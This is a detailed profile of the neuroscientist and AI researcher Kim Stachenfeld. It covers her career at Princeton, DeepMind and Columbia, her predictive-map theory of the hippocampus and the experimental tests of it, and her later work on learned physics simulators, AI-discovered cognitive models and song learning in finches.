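# Kimberly Stachenfeld: her path from Princeton neuroscience to Google DeepMind and Columbia

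## Who is Kim Stachenfeld, and how did she come to work at both DeepMind and Columbia?

Kimberly (Kim) Stachenfeld is an American computational neuroscientist and AI researcher. She is a staff research scientist at the AI laboratory Google DeepMind and an adjunct assistant professor at Columbia University's Center for Theoretical Neuroscience. According to *Kim Stachenfeld*, a 2026 biography on the neuroscience news site The Transmitter, her research applies each field to the other. She uses ideas from AI to model how brains compute, and AI tools to interpret brain data.

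Her reputation rests mostly on one idea from her doctorate. It concerns the hippocampus, a brain region needed to form new memories of events and involved in navigation. In *The hippocampus as a predictive map* (2017), Stachenfeld, Botvinick and Gershman proposed that this region represents an animal's situation by what is likely to come next. They took the theory's mathematics from AI. Two years later MIT Technology Review put her on its annual list of Innovators Under 35. In the citation, *Kimberly Stachenfeld*, the magazine praised the theory and her plan to apply its lesson to AI. AI systems of the time could efficiently learn a simple task, such as finding the sugar in a cabinet, but they were poor at noticing, as a person would, that stirring and mixing are almost the same action.

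### Tufts and the robot firefighter

Stachenfeld graduated from Tufts University in 2013 with a B.S. in chemical and biological engineering and a B.A. in mathematics. In *Kim Stachenfeld on the dance between neuroscience and artificial intelligence* (Middlebrooks, 2024), she told the podcast host Paul Middlebrooks that the engineering "doesn't actually come up that much in my day-to-day". A year earlier, in Super Data Science Podcast's *Neuroscience + Machine Learning, with Google DeepMind's Dr. Kim Stachenfeld*, the host asked what skills a future computational neuroscientist should acquire. She recommended programming, as a quick way to check one's intuitions about a model, and mathematics, because its ideas do not change with every fad. She also recommended philosophy, which surprised the host. She said her courses in the philosophy of mind might not help anybody get a job, but they help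 in doing the job properly.

She credits one of those courses with shaping her research. Daniel Dennett, the philosopher of mind, taught a class on AI at Tufts called "Language and Mind", in which he asked what it would take to design a robot firefighter. He listed what the robot would have to reason about at the same time: searching the building, deciding whether to keep looking for people or carry out those it had already found, and putting one foot in front of the other. People somehow triage decisions of such different sizes, and Stachenfeld came away thinking that behaviour has an organisation and that finding it is a good way to study the brain. Many of her early projects therefore built in an explicit high level and low level, a habit she later questioned.

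### Princeton

She went on to Princeton for a Ph.D. in computational neuroscience, which she finished in 2018. The subject had no standard curriculum, and in her experience every department taught its own version of the introductory course. Some of her classmates knew more psychology, others more mathematics, engineering or cell-level biology. Her Ph.D. grew out of a rotation with Matthew Botvinick and Samuel Gershman, one of the short trial projects that science students often do in different laboratories at the start of a doctorate. People warned her that the hippocampus was a crowded field.

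According to the Simons Foundation's *Matthew Botvinick, M.D., Ph.D*, Botvinick completed medical studies at Cornell in 1994 and a doctorate in psychology and cognitive neuroscience at Carnegie Mellon in 2001, and was a professor at Princeton until he joined DeepMind in 2016. He led the neuroscience team there for a long time. Stachenfeld recalls him describing its members as "bilingual", meaning they worked on machine-learning problems and published machine-learning papers alongside their neuroscience.

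Gershman was much nearer the start of his career. According to the CV on his lab's website, he won a postdoctoral fellowship at MIT in 2013 and the Cognitive Science Society's dissertation prize in 2014. By 2017 he was at Harvard, in the psychology department and the Center for Brain Science, and he received a Sloan Research Fellowship in 2018.

Stachenfeld, Botvinick and Gershman wrote an early paper together, *Design Principles of the Hippocampal Cognitive Map*, for the 2014 meeting of NIPS, the machine-learning conference now called NeurIPS. The paper suggested that cells in the hippocampus carry predictions about future locations, a departure from what neuroscientists thought the hippocampus did.

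### The map in the hippocampus

Some of the most famous evidence for the hippocampus's role in memory comes from a patient, H.M., whose surgeons removed a large part of it on both sides of his brain to treat epilepsy. He still remembered his life before the operation and could slowly learn new motor skills, but he could no longer form new memories of events. Stachenfeld uses parking as an everyday example. Remembering where you parked your car today is more a task for the hippocampus, which learns fast and keeps the particulars, while knowing where you usually park is more a task for the cortex, the brain's outer layer, which learns slowly from many repetitions.

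Another line of research concerned navigation. In the 1940s the psychologist Edward Tolman watched animals work their way through mazes and out of boxes. He argued that they built a cognitive map, an internal model of how places connect, and could use it to explore different routes. The dominant view then was that animals learned only associations between what they observed and what brought reward.

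Decades later, researchers found what Stachenfeld calls "a really literal correlate" of the metaphor. John O'Keefe discovered place cells while recording from the hippocampus of rats. These neurons fire when the animal is in a particular location. In one recording that Stachenfeld and colleagues use as an illustration, a rat wanders all over a square room, but a single cell fires mostly when the rat nears the upper right corner. Other cells fire in other places, and together they cover the room. May-Britt and Edvard Moser then found grid cells in the neighboring entorhinal cortex, each of which fires at many regularly spaced locations across the floor. O'Keefe and the Mosers shared a Nobel Prize for this work in 2014.

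But a map of space does not obviously explain H.M., who had trouble remembering events of all kinds. The cells also seem to respond to more than space. Stachenfeld cites an experiment by Dmitriy Aronov in which rats listened to a rising tone and had to release a lever when it reached a target pitch. The same kind of hippocampal cell appeared, but each was tuned to a particular pitch instead of a place. At Princeton, she therefore wanted a model that did not assume spatial structure. Its basic unit was the "state", which could be a location in a maze, a tone the animal was hearing, or having already eaten that day.

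### Learning from a score

"State" is a term from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI that made up the other half of her doctoral work. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error from a reward score, without being given the right answer. The usual example is a dog that gets a treat when it sits. Stachenfeld used to think of the method as a similarly warm and gentle way to raise an agent. She now calls it "a little bit cruel", and in her lectures she explains why using the example of a biology student.

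In unsupervised learning, a student might read a pile of textbooks and look for patterns, grouping together everything that has to do with mitochondria. In supervised learning, the student takes tests and compares each answer with the correct one. In reinforcement learning, the student takes tests but gets only a score, such as 35, without corrections or the maximum possible score. If the next test earns 37, the student doesn't know what helped.

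This leaves the student with two problems. The first, which researchers call credit assignment, is working out which answers earned the points. The second, the exploration problem, is finding out how many points other answers would have earned, which the student can only do by trying them. The advantage of such a limited signal is that it doesn't require a teacher with an answer key. An animal in the wild has no such teacher, so it has little choice but to use this kind of signal if it is to learn from experience.

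A rat that learned only from rewards would learn nothing in a maze until it first found some cheese, and an animal outdoors might fall off a cliff before it found any food. Stachenfeld's dissertation was about what an animal can learn before it finds a reward, such as which corridors join up and how to get back to the start. When the rat finally finds the cheese, it can connect it to all the places it already knows.

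How much such preparation helps depends on how the animal stores what it has found. A representation is the form in which a brain or a network encodes its input, and it determines what is easy to compute from that input. A greyscale representation, for example, is useless for telling red from green. Stachenfeld's dissertation was titled *Learning Neural Representations that Support Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, according to Wikipedia's *Draft:Kim Stachenfeld*, an unreviewed entry that also names Botvinick as her adviser. She investigated which way of encoding experience would be most useful to a reinforcement learner that then uses it. Her answer drew on the successor representation, Peter Dayan's 1990s proposal to describe each state by the states likely to follow it.

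The question came out of machine learning, and Stachenfeld has described the motivation as "neural networky." A neural network re-encodes its input at every layer, and what it keeps at one layer limits what the next can do. At this stage, though, she and her collaborators worked with models small enough to set up in linear algebra and compute exactly, rather than training neural networks.

### The move to DeepMind

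Stachenfeld was affiliated with DeepMind before she received her Ph.D. in 2018, although her own summary, "After I graduated, I was at DeepMind," suggests that she joined afterward. The predictive-map paper, published in October 2017, listed her at both DeepMind and the Princeton Neuroscience Institute, and DeepMind's web post about it marks only Gershman as an external author. In May 2018, her entry in Anne's List, a directory of women in systems neuroscience, still listed her at both places.

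By the autumn of 2018, Stachenfeld no longer listed Princeton as an affiliation. A review of research on cognitive maps that she co-wrote (Behrens, Muller and colleagues, 2018) lists her only at DeepMind in London, and she was a research scientist there when Cashin-Garbutt interviewed her that October in *The hippocampus* (2018). None of these sources gives a starting date, but they are consistent with her joining DeepMind in some capacity by October 2017, while she was finishing her doctorate, and working only there after graduating. Botvinick had been at DeepMind since 2016.

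At DeepMind, Stachenfeld wanted to learn about neural networks. She was curious whether the ideas she had studied in small, tractable models would work at a larger scale, but she was also being prudent, since she could see "a lot more people doing neural networks here than linear algebra". She joined Pete Battaglia's group, which was training networks to simulate physical systems, because its work was the closest in machine learning to the questions about relations and predictions that she had brought from Princeton.

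### Mondays at Columbia

Stachenfeld's Columbia post came later, but she had it by October 2023. *Predictive auxiliary objectives in deep RL mimic learning in the brain* (Fang and Stachenfeld, 2023), from that month, lists her at both Google DeepMind and Columbia's Center for Theoretical Neuroscience.

Sources disagree about Stachenfeld's title at Columbia. Simons Foundation's *Kimberly Stachenfeld, Ph.D* lists her as "affiliate faculty", and the Super Data Science host introduced her as an affiliate professor. She told Middlebrooks that she was an "adjunct associate professor", and added that the title came with a lot of asterisks. The most reliable source is probably Columbia University's own page, *Kimberly L. Stachenfeld*, from 2026, which lists her as Adjunct Assistant Professor of Neuroscience in the Zuckerman Institute. The Transmitter's biography gives the same title. At DeepMind,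 she was a research scientist in 2018 and 2023, a senior research scientist in 2024 and a staff research scientist by 2026.

In 2023 she spent Mondays at Columbia, where she met students and the other theory professors and went to the lab meeting. She worked the other four days for DeepMind at Google's New York office, though she said Fridays were "a bit hit or miss". The arrangement was much the same in 2024. She was officially at Columbia one day a week, usually Monday, and sometimes went in on Friday too, since Google allowed hybrid working.

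Because she has so little time at the university, she mostly advises. Students and postdoctoral researchers drive the projects, which lets her take part in a greater variety of them, and the subjects lean towards neuroscience and theory. Some projects are about how the brain does something, or whether a neural network that seems to do it the same way really does. Others involve analysing data from other laboratories. In one paper, she and Ching Fang, a researcher at the Columbia center, gave a reinforcement-learning system an extra task, predicting what would happen next. They looked at how this changed the representations in different parts of the system and whether the changes resembled those in the brain.

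None of these projects requires training an enormous model. A university group can study a large model that someone else has trained, but Stachenfeld sees little sense in it trying to build one. She keeps the projects that benefit from scale at DeepMind, which has the infrastructure for them. In 2024, at both Columbia and DeepMind, she was studying what memory adds to learning. In neuroscience, the question is when and how the hippocampus should be active, and a fairly small, abstract model is often enough to produce hypotheses. At DeepMind, she could explore the same idea with a large language model that looks things up in Wikipedia as it answers. She said an academic could try that too, but it would be harder.

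Middlebrooks asked her whether the division was necessary. His father, who had worked at IBM, once suggested to him that industry might be a better place to figure out how brains work. Stachenfeld partly agreed. When a problem suits a company's goals, she said, more people work on it together, and managers break it into parts and follow up on each. But she saw no obvious financial motive for understanding the brain, apart from the drugs or technology that might result, and universities let many small groups each try their own ideas. She thought DeepMind had interests beyond products, since a company also benefits from being seen to contribute to science, but its research will still change as the company changes. Grant funding is unpredictable too, she said, but changes may come sooner in industry.

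## What did her doctoral work propose about the hippocampus, and has it held up?

Stachenfeld's doctoral theory, that the hippocampus represents each situation by what is likely to follow it, fitted a wide range of existing recordings. Some newer experiments support its broad claim that an animal's habitual routes shape its hippocampal map. Evidence from place cells has given less support to its specific mathematics. In one experiment, rats learned which doors were locked, but their place cells did not change their firing. In a comparison of six models, adding prediction did not significantly improve an explanation based on walls.

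### Dayan's successor representation

An animal deciding where to go needs to estimate how much reward, such as food, each choice will bring in the long run. Reinforcement learning had two standard ways to do this. A model-free learner stores one number for each place, its value, and adjusts it after every trip. Looking up a value is quick, but if the food moves, the stored values are wrong until more trips correct them. A model-based learner stores how the places connect and simulates possible journeys. It can adapt as soon as it knows where the food has gone, but the number of journeys grows rapidly as it looks further ahead.

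In 1993 Peter Dayan found a method that falls between these two. He split value into how often the learner will visit each state and how much reward it gets there:

V = MR

Here R lists the reward at each state and V the resulting values. M is the successor representation, a table that gives, for each starting state, the expected number of future visits to every state. Later visits count for less, and the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much less. If T holds the probabilities of moving from one state to another in a single step, then T² holds the probabilities for two steps, and so on. Adding them all up gives

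M = I + γT + γ²T² + … = (I − γT)⁻¹

where I, the identity matrix, counts the visit that the animal is making now.

Suppose a rat runs along a one-way track from A to B to C, where the run ends, and γ is 0.5. M is then:

| Starting from | Visits to A | Visits to B | Visits to C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The entry for C in the top row is 0.25 because C is two steps from A, and 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. With a reward of 8 at C, the values of A, B and C are 2, 4 and 8. If the reward moves to B, they become 4, 8 and 0. The rat can work out the new values without running the track again, because M has not changed.

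A change to the track itself is harder for the rat to adapt to. If the reward is back at C but the way from B to C is blocked, the old M still values A at 2, although the true value is now 0 because a rat starting there can't reach the reward. The rat has to relearn M, which it can do with a simple rule. After each step, it adjusts the row for the place it has just left towards one visit to that place plus γ times the row for the place it has reached. Corrections therefore move backwards along the track. The rat first learns that B no longer leads to C, and it lowers its expectation at A only on a later run.

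M also depends on the animal's habits. If a rat has always turned left at a fork, its M contains almost no expected visits to the right-hand arm, so cheese at the end of that arm will seem nearly worthless from the fork. Stachenfeld and colleagues acknowledged this limit and recommended that an animal keep some randomness in its choices until it is very certain of the best path. In DeepMind's post about the theory, they wrote that the brain probably coordinates many types of learning at once, so they did not expect it to rely on M alone.

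### From a table to neurons

In their 2014 conference paper, Stachenfeld and colleagues asked how neurons would fire if the brain used Dayan's method. They supposed that each place cell stands for one state and fires in proportion to the expected, discounted number of visits to that state. At any moment, the population would then represent one row of M, the forecast from where the animal is now. Recording a single cell as the animal moves about would show one column of M.

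On the track, the column for C is 0.25, 0.5, 1. The cell for C would fire weakly at A, more strongly at B and most strongly at C. Its place field, the area where the cell is active, would stretch backwards along the track, against the direction of travel. If a place cell marked only the distance to a spot, its field would be symmetrical. The two accounts are hard to tell apart in an open room, because an animal that wanders at random is likely to visit nearby places sooner than distant ones. Both accounts then give a round field that fades towards the edge.

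Two spots on opposite sides of a wall may be a few centimetres apart but many steps apart for an animal walking between them, so a successor field should stop at the wall. If narrow doorways connect several rooms, a wandering animal will mostly stay in the room it is in. The states within a room then predict one another and should have similar codes. A state need not be a place, so the same should hold for a sequence of pictures or events.

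The 2014 paper also proposed that grid cells represent the eigenvectors of M. M turns one list of numbers, such as the reward at each place, into another, such as the value of each place. An eigenvector is a list that M rescales without changing its pattern. In an open room, these patterns look like waves, some with a single rise across the whole floor and others with many regularly spaced peaks. Neurons cannot fire at a negative rate, so Stachenfeld and colleagues set negative numbers to zero, and many of the finer patterns then resembled the firing of grid cells.

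These patterns would be useful to a brain because they compress the map. A few broad patterns give a rough version of M, and finer ones add detail. Leaving out the finest patterns also removes noise while the animal is still learning, without blurring the map across walls.

The same patterns work for any discount factor γ. If T multiplies a pattern by λ, M multiplies it by 1/(1 − γλ). For a broad pattern with λ = 0.9 and a fine one with λ = 0.1, the multipliers are about 1.8 and 1.05 when γ is 0.5, but 5.3 and 1.1 when γ is 0.9. A longer horizon thus puts more weight on the broad patterns, and one set of grid cells could support both short-range and long-range maps. The broad patterns also tend to change sign at doorways. Stachenfeld and colleagues used these sign changes to divide a simulated four-room enclosure into its rooms, and suggested that the brain might find useful subgoals in the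 same way.

### The recordings it fitted

Most of the evidence in the 2014 and 2017 papers came from other people's earlier experiments. Rats that repeatedly ran one way along a track had place fields that stretched backwards, as the column for C does. When a barrier in a maze forced rats to take a detour, the fields near the barrier changed much more than those far away. In another experiment, animals swam around a ring-shaped pool to a hidden platform. The segment with the platform contained the most place fields, and the segment just before it the second most. The successor model produced a similar asymmetry.

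The non-spatial evidence came from human brain scans. In one study, volunteers watched a sequence of abstract pictures whose order followed a hidden network of several tightly connected clusters. Pictures from the same cluster came to evoke similar activity in the hippocampus. In another study, people moved around a virtual city where they could teleport between some locations. Objects evoked more similar activity if they were close in space, and also if they were close in travel time. Stachenfeld and colleagues reproduced both effects with M.

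To study grid cells, they simulated rooms of different shapes. Recorded grid patterns tend to line up with the walls in square rooms, while their orientation varies in circular ones. The eigenvectors did the same, and they also broke up into repeating pieces in a maze of parallel corridors, as real grid patterns do.

The theory did not fit all the data. M predicts larger place fields near a reward, but in the ring-shaped pool, fields near the reward were about the same size as those elsewhere. The team called the theory "an incomplete account" of how reward affects place fields. In rectangular rooms, the eigenvectors can have different spacing along the two walls, whereas a real grid usually has about the same spacing in every direction. The team thought that extra constraints, such as forbidding negative values from the start, could fix this mismatch.

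The model deserves attention because it explains so many results with one equation, but its authors knew most of these results when they built it, and several have other explanations. For example, a new barrier changes where a rat can go, but it also adds a wall, and some neurons respond to walls at a particular distance and direction. If these boundary cells drive place cells, a barrier will alter nearby place fields whether or not the hippocampus predicts anything.

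### Locked doors and odd-shaped rooms

In *Hippocampal place cells encode global location but not connectivity*, Duvelle, Grieves and colleagues (2021) tested the effect of changing the connections between places without changing the shape of the maze. They trained five rats in four identical boxes arranged in a square, with swinging doors that the experimenters could lock in one or both directions. A bell signalled which box the rat should go to for food. The rats quickly learned which doors were locked, and pushed them less from the first quarter of a session.

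The place cells hardly responded when Duvelle and colleagues changed the doors. The team recorded 261 cells in sequences where they locked one door completely, and 161 in sequences where they made all the doors one-way. Locking doors changed the cells' maps no more than repeating a session with every door open did. Of the 261 cells, 13 changed as expected if they were responding to the locked door, but chance drift between open sessions could explain that many.

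Only three of the 56 cells with fields near a locked door showed an effect of the locking, although the predictive map implies that the effect should be clearest there. A short horizon could explain a weak effect farther from the door. The analysis covered only periods when rats were foraging inside a box, and a foraging rat rarely goes through a door in the next few seconds, so locking it would barely change M. The rats evidently knew about the doors, and Duvelle and colleagues suggested that this knowledge was stored in other brain regions or by other mechanisms.

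By 2024, Stachenfeld worried that researchers were not testing their many models on the same data. She told Middlebrooks that one model would capture a picture from one paper and another model a picture from a different paper, and nobody would find out which models were incompatible. A few months later, Lee, Keinath and colleagues (2024) published the kind of comparison she wanted in *Identifying representational structure in CA1 to benchmark theoretical models of cognitive mapping*. They recorded 5,413 neurons in CA1, a subregion of the hippocampus, while mice explored a 75-centimetre square. They made ten differently shaped rooms by blocking off parts of the square with walls. They measured how similar the neural code was between each part of each room and every other part, then ran six models along the mice's actual paths and compared the results.

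The best model, in which boundary cells drove place cells, fitted the data as well as the noise in the recordings allowed. Adding successor learning to the boundary cells gave a fit in the same range, but no significant improvement. Successor learning on top of ordinary place cells did much worse. The fit depended on how the model described the animal's position, and learning from the animal's behaviour made little difference. However, the mice had no particular destination, so the experiment was a weak test of the predictive map's distinctive effects. Successor learning may still occur in CA1, but it isn't needed to explain these recordings.

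The theory has better support from mice that had more freedom to form habits. In *The predictive structure of navigation determines mouse CA1 representational structure*, researchers tracked CA1 activity as inexperienced mice learned an environment with several identically shaped compartments. The activity came to differ between compartments in a pattern particular to each mouse, which its past routes explained. Compartments with similar places in a mouse's usual journeys had similar neural codes. When the experimenters changed the available routes, the neural map reorganised to match the new journeys.

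This is close to what the theory predicts, and it seems to contradict the locked-door result. Experience may be part of the reason, because Duvelle's rats already knew their maze and each change lasted only two sessions of about 23 minutes, while M changes only through repeated travel. The mouse study also helps explain Lee's comparison, since neither prediction nor geometry was enough on its own. The model that worked made predictions from inputs that already contained information about the shape of the space.

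### One step downstream

Another possibility is that researchers have been looking for the predictive map in slightly the wrong place. In *Subicular spatial codes arise from predictive mapping*, Bennett, de Cothi and colleagues (2025) looked in the subiculum, the main output structure of the hippocampus. They calculated successor predictions from place cell inputs, using the paths of real rodents. They then used a version of Lee's similarity method to compare the models with recordings.

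In the subiculum, the successor model's correlation with the data was 0.90, against 0.79 for place cells alone. In CA1, the figures were 0.84 and 0.82, a difference that was not statistically significant. The model's fit depended partly on the rodents' habit of running along walls and lingering in corners. When Bennett and colleagues replaced the real paths with random ones, the correlation in the subiculum fell to 0.86. The model also produced cells that fire in corners, which researchers had found in the subiculum. In a square room, these made up 6% of the model's cells and 7% of the recorded ones, but none of the simulated place cells.

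If this is right, the brain has something like M, but builds it from place cells instead of storing it in them. That would keep the mathematics of the 2017 paper but change its central anatomical claim. The subiculum also seemed to predict over longer periods than CA1, so the two regions may differ partly in degree.

Other recent results support prediction in general but don't establish this equation in particular. PsyPost's *Hippocampal neurons shift their activity backward in time to anticipate rewards* describes mice learning a memory task for a milkshake. Some hippocampal cells first fired when the mouse got the milkshake, then began to fire earlier in the task over weeks of training. A successor cell for the reward would also start firing before it, though without noise it should still fire most at the reward itself. In *Successor-like representation guides the prediction of future events*,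 Ekman, Kusch and colleagues (2023) reported successor-like activity in both the visual cortex and the hippocampus of people who had learned a four-item sequence.

Quinn Lee, who had led the six-model comparison, appeared with the AI researcher Marlos Machado in Amii's *What AI can teach us about how our brains map our world* (2026). Machado's group had trained a network to navigate from visual scenes. The network developed place cells and then grid cells without being designed to, and its map resembled data from mice. Lee and Machado suggested that brains may form similar representations of things that happen close together in time. M has this property, but so do other learning schemes.

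### How neurons might compute it

The 2017 paper gave a learning rule but no circuit. Fang, Aronov and colleagues (2022) showed in *Neural learning rules for generating flexible predictions and computing the successor representation* that a network whose neurons feed back into one another will calculate M if the strengths of its connections match the transition probabilities in T. On the track, if the neuron for A is activated with a strength of 1 and each connection passes on half of what it receives, the neuron for B settles at 0.5 and the one for C at 0.25, which is the top row of M. The connections only have to store single steps because the network's activity adds up the longer journeys.

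Bennett and colleagues describe another possible mechanism. As a rat moves, its place cells fire in rapid sequences, with cells for more distant upcoming places firing later. Connections between neurons can strengthen or weaken depending on which neuron fires first. Together, these effects could let downstream cells quickly learn which places tend to follow which. Both mechanisms make the theory biologically plausible, but neither is evidence that the hippocampus works this way.

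### Where the animal came from

Stachenfeld thinks prediction is only part of what the hippocampus represents. "There's a lot of retrospective structure that it represents too," she told Middlebrooks. When an animal reaches the same place by different routes, its hippocampal activity differs according to where it came from, even if it is heading to the same destination. In 2018 she told Cashin-Garbutt about a related effect, in which a place cell that fires on several routes may, with experience, come to fire on only one.

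In its simplest form, M cannot do this. Each place has one row, so once two routes have met, the forecast is the same whichever way the animal came. A modeller can distinguish the routes by treating "at the junction, from the left" and "at the junction, from the right" as different states, which gives each its own row. But this puts the memory of the route into the definition of the state, and the theory does not explain how the brain arrived at that definition. Lee's comparison points to the same gap, since the description of the animal's position affected the fit far more than the predictive learning did. Some newer models therefore concentrate on the inputs. *A predictive map learned from diverse entorhinal inputs*, for example, uses a wider range of signals from the entorhinal cortex to explain how place cells reorganise when the context changes.

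## What has she worked on since the PhD?

Since her doctorate, Stachenfeld has moved from theories she could solve exactly to neural networks she has to train and test. At DeepMind she first helped build simulators that learn physics from examples. In more recent papers, she and her coauthors use AI to look for explanations of how people and animals learn, and study when neural networks can apply what they have learned to new cases.

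### Learned simulators

Battaglia's group at DeepMind mainly used graph neural networks, which apply the same learned rule to every pair of connected items. These networks suit physical systems because their parts act on their neighbours.

To simulate water, such a network treats the liquid as a cloud of particles and connects those that lie close together. Each particle carries a list of numbers that describes its state, such as its recent velocity. The network then updates these lists in rounds of "message passing". One round has three steps:

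1. For each connected pair, a small neural network reads the numbers of both particles and of the connection between them, and produces a new list of numbers, the message.
2. Each particle adds up the messages that reach it.
3. A second small network combines this sum with the particle's own numbers to produce its updated list.

If particle A is close to B, and B is close to C, A gets information only about B in the first round. In the second round it also gets information about C, because B's numbers now depend on C's. After several rounds, a final network turns each particle's numbers into a prediction of how it will move. The simulator moves the particles, works out again which ones are close together, and repeats the process from the predicted state.

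The model is trained to predict only the next step, but a useful simulation may need hundreds of steps, and each small error feeds into the next one. Turbulence is a hard test because small eddies affect large ones. Classical solvers calculate the flow from the equations of physics. On a coarse grid they blur out the small eddies, and a grid fine enough to follow them takes a lot of computing time.

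Stachenfeld worked with astrophysicists at the Flatiron Institute in New York on *Learned Coarse Models for Efficient Turbulence Simulation* (Stachenfeld, Fielding and colleagues, 2021). They tried to get the benefits of a fine grid while computing on a coarse one. In their main test, they simulated a turbulent gas with Athena++, an astrophysics solver, on a grid with 128 points along each side. They reduced the results to 32 points a side, kept one time step in 64, and trained a network to predict each coarse state from the one before. The training examples still contained the large-scale effects of small eddies, even though the coarse grid could not show all of those eddies. The best network was a convolutional one, a type designed for regular grids, but its overall layout and training method came from the graph-based simulators.

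The network predicted the energy at each point of the gas more accurately than Athena++ did on the same grid of 32 points a side, but less accurately than Athena++ did with 64. It reproduced how the energy varied across large and small scales better than either. It also ran about 1,000 times as fast as the full-resolution solver, partly because the network ran on a graphics processor and Athena++ on an eight-core CPU.

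To stop errors from building up, the team added a little random noise to the training inputs. This made the network slightly worse at predicting a single step, but it learned to correct small mistakes, and its long simulations became stable. Longer time steps also helped, up to a point, because taking fewer steps left fewer chances for error.

Even with the noise, the gas's total mass, momentum and energy drifted during the simulations, although they were constant in every training example. The network also did badly when the gas's starting motion involved more squeezing and less swirling than in training. In another test, two gases of different density mixed and cooled. Astrophysicists wanted to know how the flow changes in wider boxes, where a fast substitute would be most valuable because direct simulation takes too much computing. A network trained on only one width got the trend wrong,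 and training on several widths did not make it reliable beyond them.

The group also used learned simulators for design. In *Physical Design using Differentiable Learned Simulators* (2022), Kelsey Allen, Tatiana Lopez-Guevara, Stachenfeld and colleagues looked for shapes that would send water where they wanted it. Allen, Lopez-Guevara and Stachenfeld contributed equally.

In one task, water poured from a pipe onto a landscape with 625 adjustable heights and had to land in two or three separate pools. The computer ran the learned simulator for 50 steps and scored how close the water came to the pools. A neural network is differentiable, so one can calculate how a small change in any input would alter the output. The computer could therefore trace the score back through all 50 steps to calculate whether to raise or lower each height. It adjusted the landscape and reran the simulation until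 the water reached the pools.

The usual alternative is to try many random designs and build on the best ones. With the same learned simulator, this scored 30 to 85 times worse on the landscapes. In smaller two-dimensional tasks, the team could also run random search with the classical simulator that had supplied the training data. The learned simulator still produced designs that were 4% to 38% better, because knowing which way to adjust a design helped more than perfect accuracy. Allen and colleagues scored the final designs in the classical simulators, so a design could not succeed by exploiting the network's mistakes, but they did not test any with real water.

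The two-dimensional simulator was trained only on water hitting one to four straight lines, yet it helped design curved cups and mazes with dozens of parts. Allen and colleagues suspected that it had learned how water behaves at each point of contact, which stays the same whatever the overall shape. The same approach produced a wing section with a drag coefficient of 0.01919, compared with 0.01902 from specialised aerodynamic software, and averaging over five networks lowered it to 0.01898. However, tracing the score backwards doesn't help if the water never touches the tool, because small changes to the tool then don't affect the score.

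Battaglia and others in the group later used graph neural networks to forecast weather, most prominently in GraphCast, a global model that DeepMind released in 2023.

### Programs that explain choices

A simulator can be useful even if nobody understands how it works, but psychologists who model behaviour usually want an explanation. For learning from reward, that explanation is often a short program. The standard one stores a value for each option and, after each reward, moves the chosen option's value part of the way towards that reward. A learning rate of 0.5 moves it halfway, so a value of 40 becomes 50 after a reward of 60. The program predicts that the person or animal will tend to choose options with high values. Neural networks trained on such choices often predict them better, but they don't reveal what rule the person or animal follows.

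Stachenfeld, her DeepMind colleagues Pablo Samuel Castro, Kevin Miller and Maria Eckstein, and others tried using a language model to write better programs. In *Discovering Symbolic Cognitive Models from Human and Animal Behavior* (Castro, Tomasev and colleagues, 2025), they adapted FunSearch, a DeepMind tool. The language model receives some existing programs and writes a changed version. The computer fits the new program's adjustable numbers, such as its learning rate, to each subject's choices and scores its predictions. High-scoring programs are more likely to be used as the basis for further changes. After many rounds, the search produced programs that predicted the choices of humans, rats and fruit flies better than the best hand-written model for each species.

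In an early account of the project, Castro Rivadeneira, Stachenfeld and colleagues (2025) reported that a neural network still did better on the rat data. They also found that the language model wrote better programs when the prompt described the experiment and suggested reinforcement learning as a framework, so some of the method's success depends on existing theory.

The follow-up closed most of the gap with neural networks. In *AI-Discovered Cognitive Models Reveal Novel Insights into Human and Animal Learning*, Kasenberg, Castro and colleagues (2026) replaced FunSearch with the newer AlphaEvolve and used five datasets from humans, monkeys, rats and flies. They developed the programs on half of the subjects and tested them on the rest, scoring each program by the average probability it gave to the choice the subject actually made. The best programs beat the hand-written models by 5.8 percentage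 points for humans, 1.4 for one rat task and about 0.5 for the other three datasets. Averaged over all five, they performed about as well as neural networks, doing better on three datasets and worse on the human one.

But these programs were long, repetitive and hard to understand. In a second stage, the language model had to simplify them while keeping a set share of their advantage over the hand-written model. When that share was half, the resulting programs were simpler than the hand-written ones by a standard measure of code complexity, and nearly all of them still predicted better.

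The most surprising result came from people who repeatedly chose among four keys and earned between 1 and 100 points each time. In the discovered programs, the value of the chosen key could become the latest reward, with no gradual averaging, while the values of the other keys drifted towards the recent average. Suppose someone presses the same key twice and earns 80 points, then 50. Under the standard rule, the earlier 80 still makes that key more attractive. In the new program, the 50 replaces the 80 as that key's value, but the 80 has raised the values of the other three keys, so the 80 should encourage the person to switch. Kasenberg and colleagues went back to the data and found this pattern.

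The monkey programs also departed from earlier models, which treated a new picture's novelty as a bonus added to its expected reward, so the two had to fade at the same rate. The programs tracked novelty separately and came closer to the monkeys' strong initial preference for new pictures. In a rat task designed to separate model-free from model-based learning, the programs usually contained both, but removing the model-free part generally made little or no difference to their predictions.

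Kasenberg and colleagues rightly treat the programs as candidate hypotheses. They checked the switching pattern in the same dataset that produced the program, so the program captured something real about these people's choices, but a different mechanism could produce the same choices. A stronger test would be to look for separate brain signals for novelty and reward, or to run a new kind of experiment.

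### How young finches learn to sing

Stachenfeld has also contributed to a study that directly measured a learning signal in the brain. A young male zebra finch memorises an adult's song and then practises it for weeks, with no food or other outside reward for getting it right. In *Natural behaviour is learned through dopamine-mediated reinforcement*, Kasdin, Duffy and colleagues (2025) asked whether the bird's brain produces its own signal of how well it sang. Stachenfeld worked on the data analysis and modelling, helped edit the paper and was one of its three supervisors.

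The team recorded six birds from 61 to 100 days of age while measuring dopamine in Area X, a brain region involved in singing. They compared each attempt at a syllable with the bird's eventual adult version. Dopamine rose when an attempt was closer to that version than the previous 11 had been on average, and fell when it was further away. Dopamine differed significantly between the best and worst attempts for all 25 syllables. Later in the day, the song also tended to shift towards the variations that had come with more dopamine.

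This fits a reinforcement-learning rule in which the learning signal is the current score minus the expected score. Under this rule, a mediocre attempt should produce a stronger signal in a bird that has recently been singing badly than in one that has been singing well. The effect was consistent but small, with the current and recent attempts together explaining only about 1% of the variation in dopamine from one attempt to the next.

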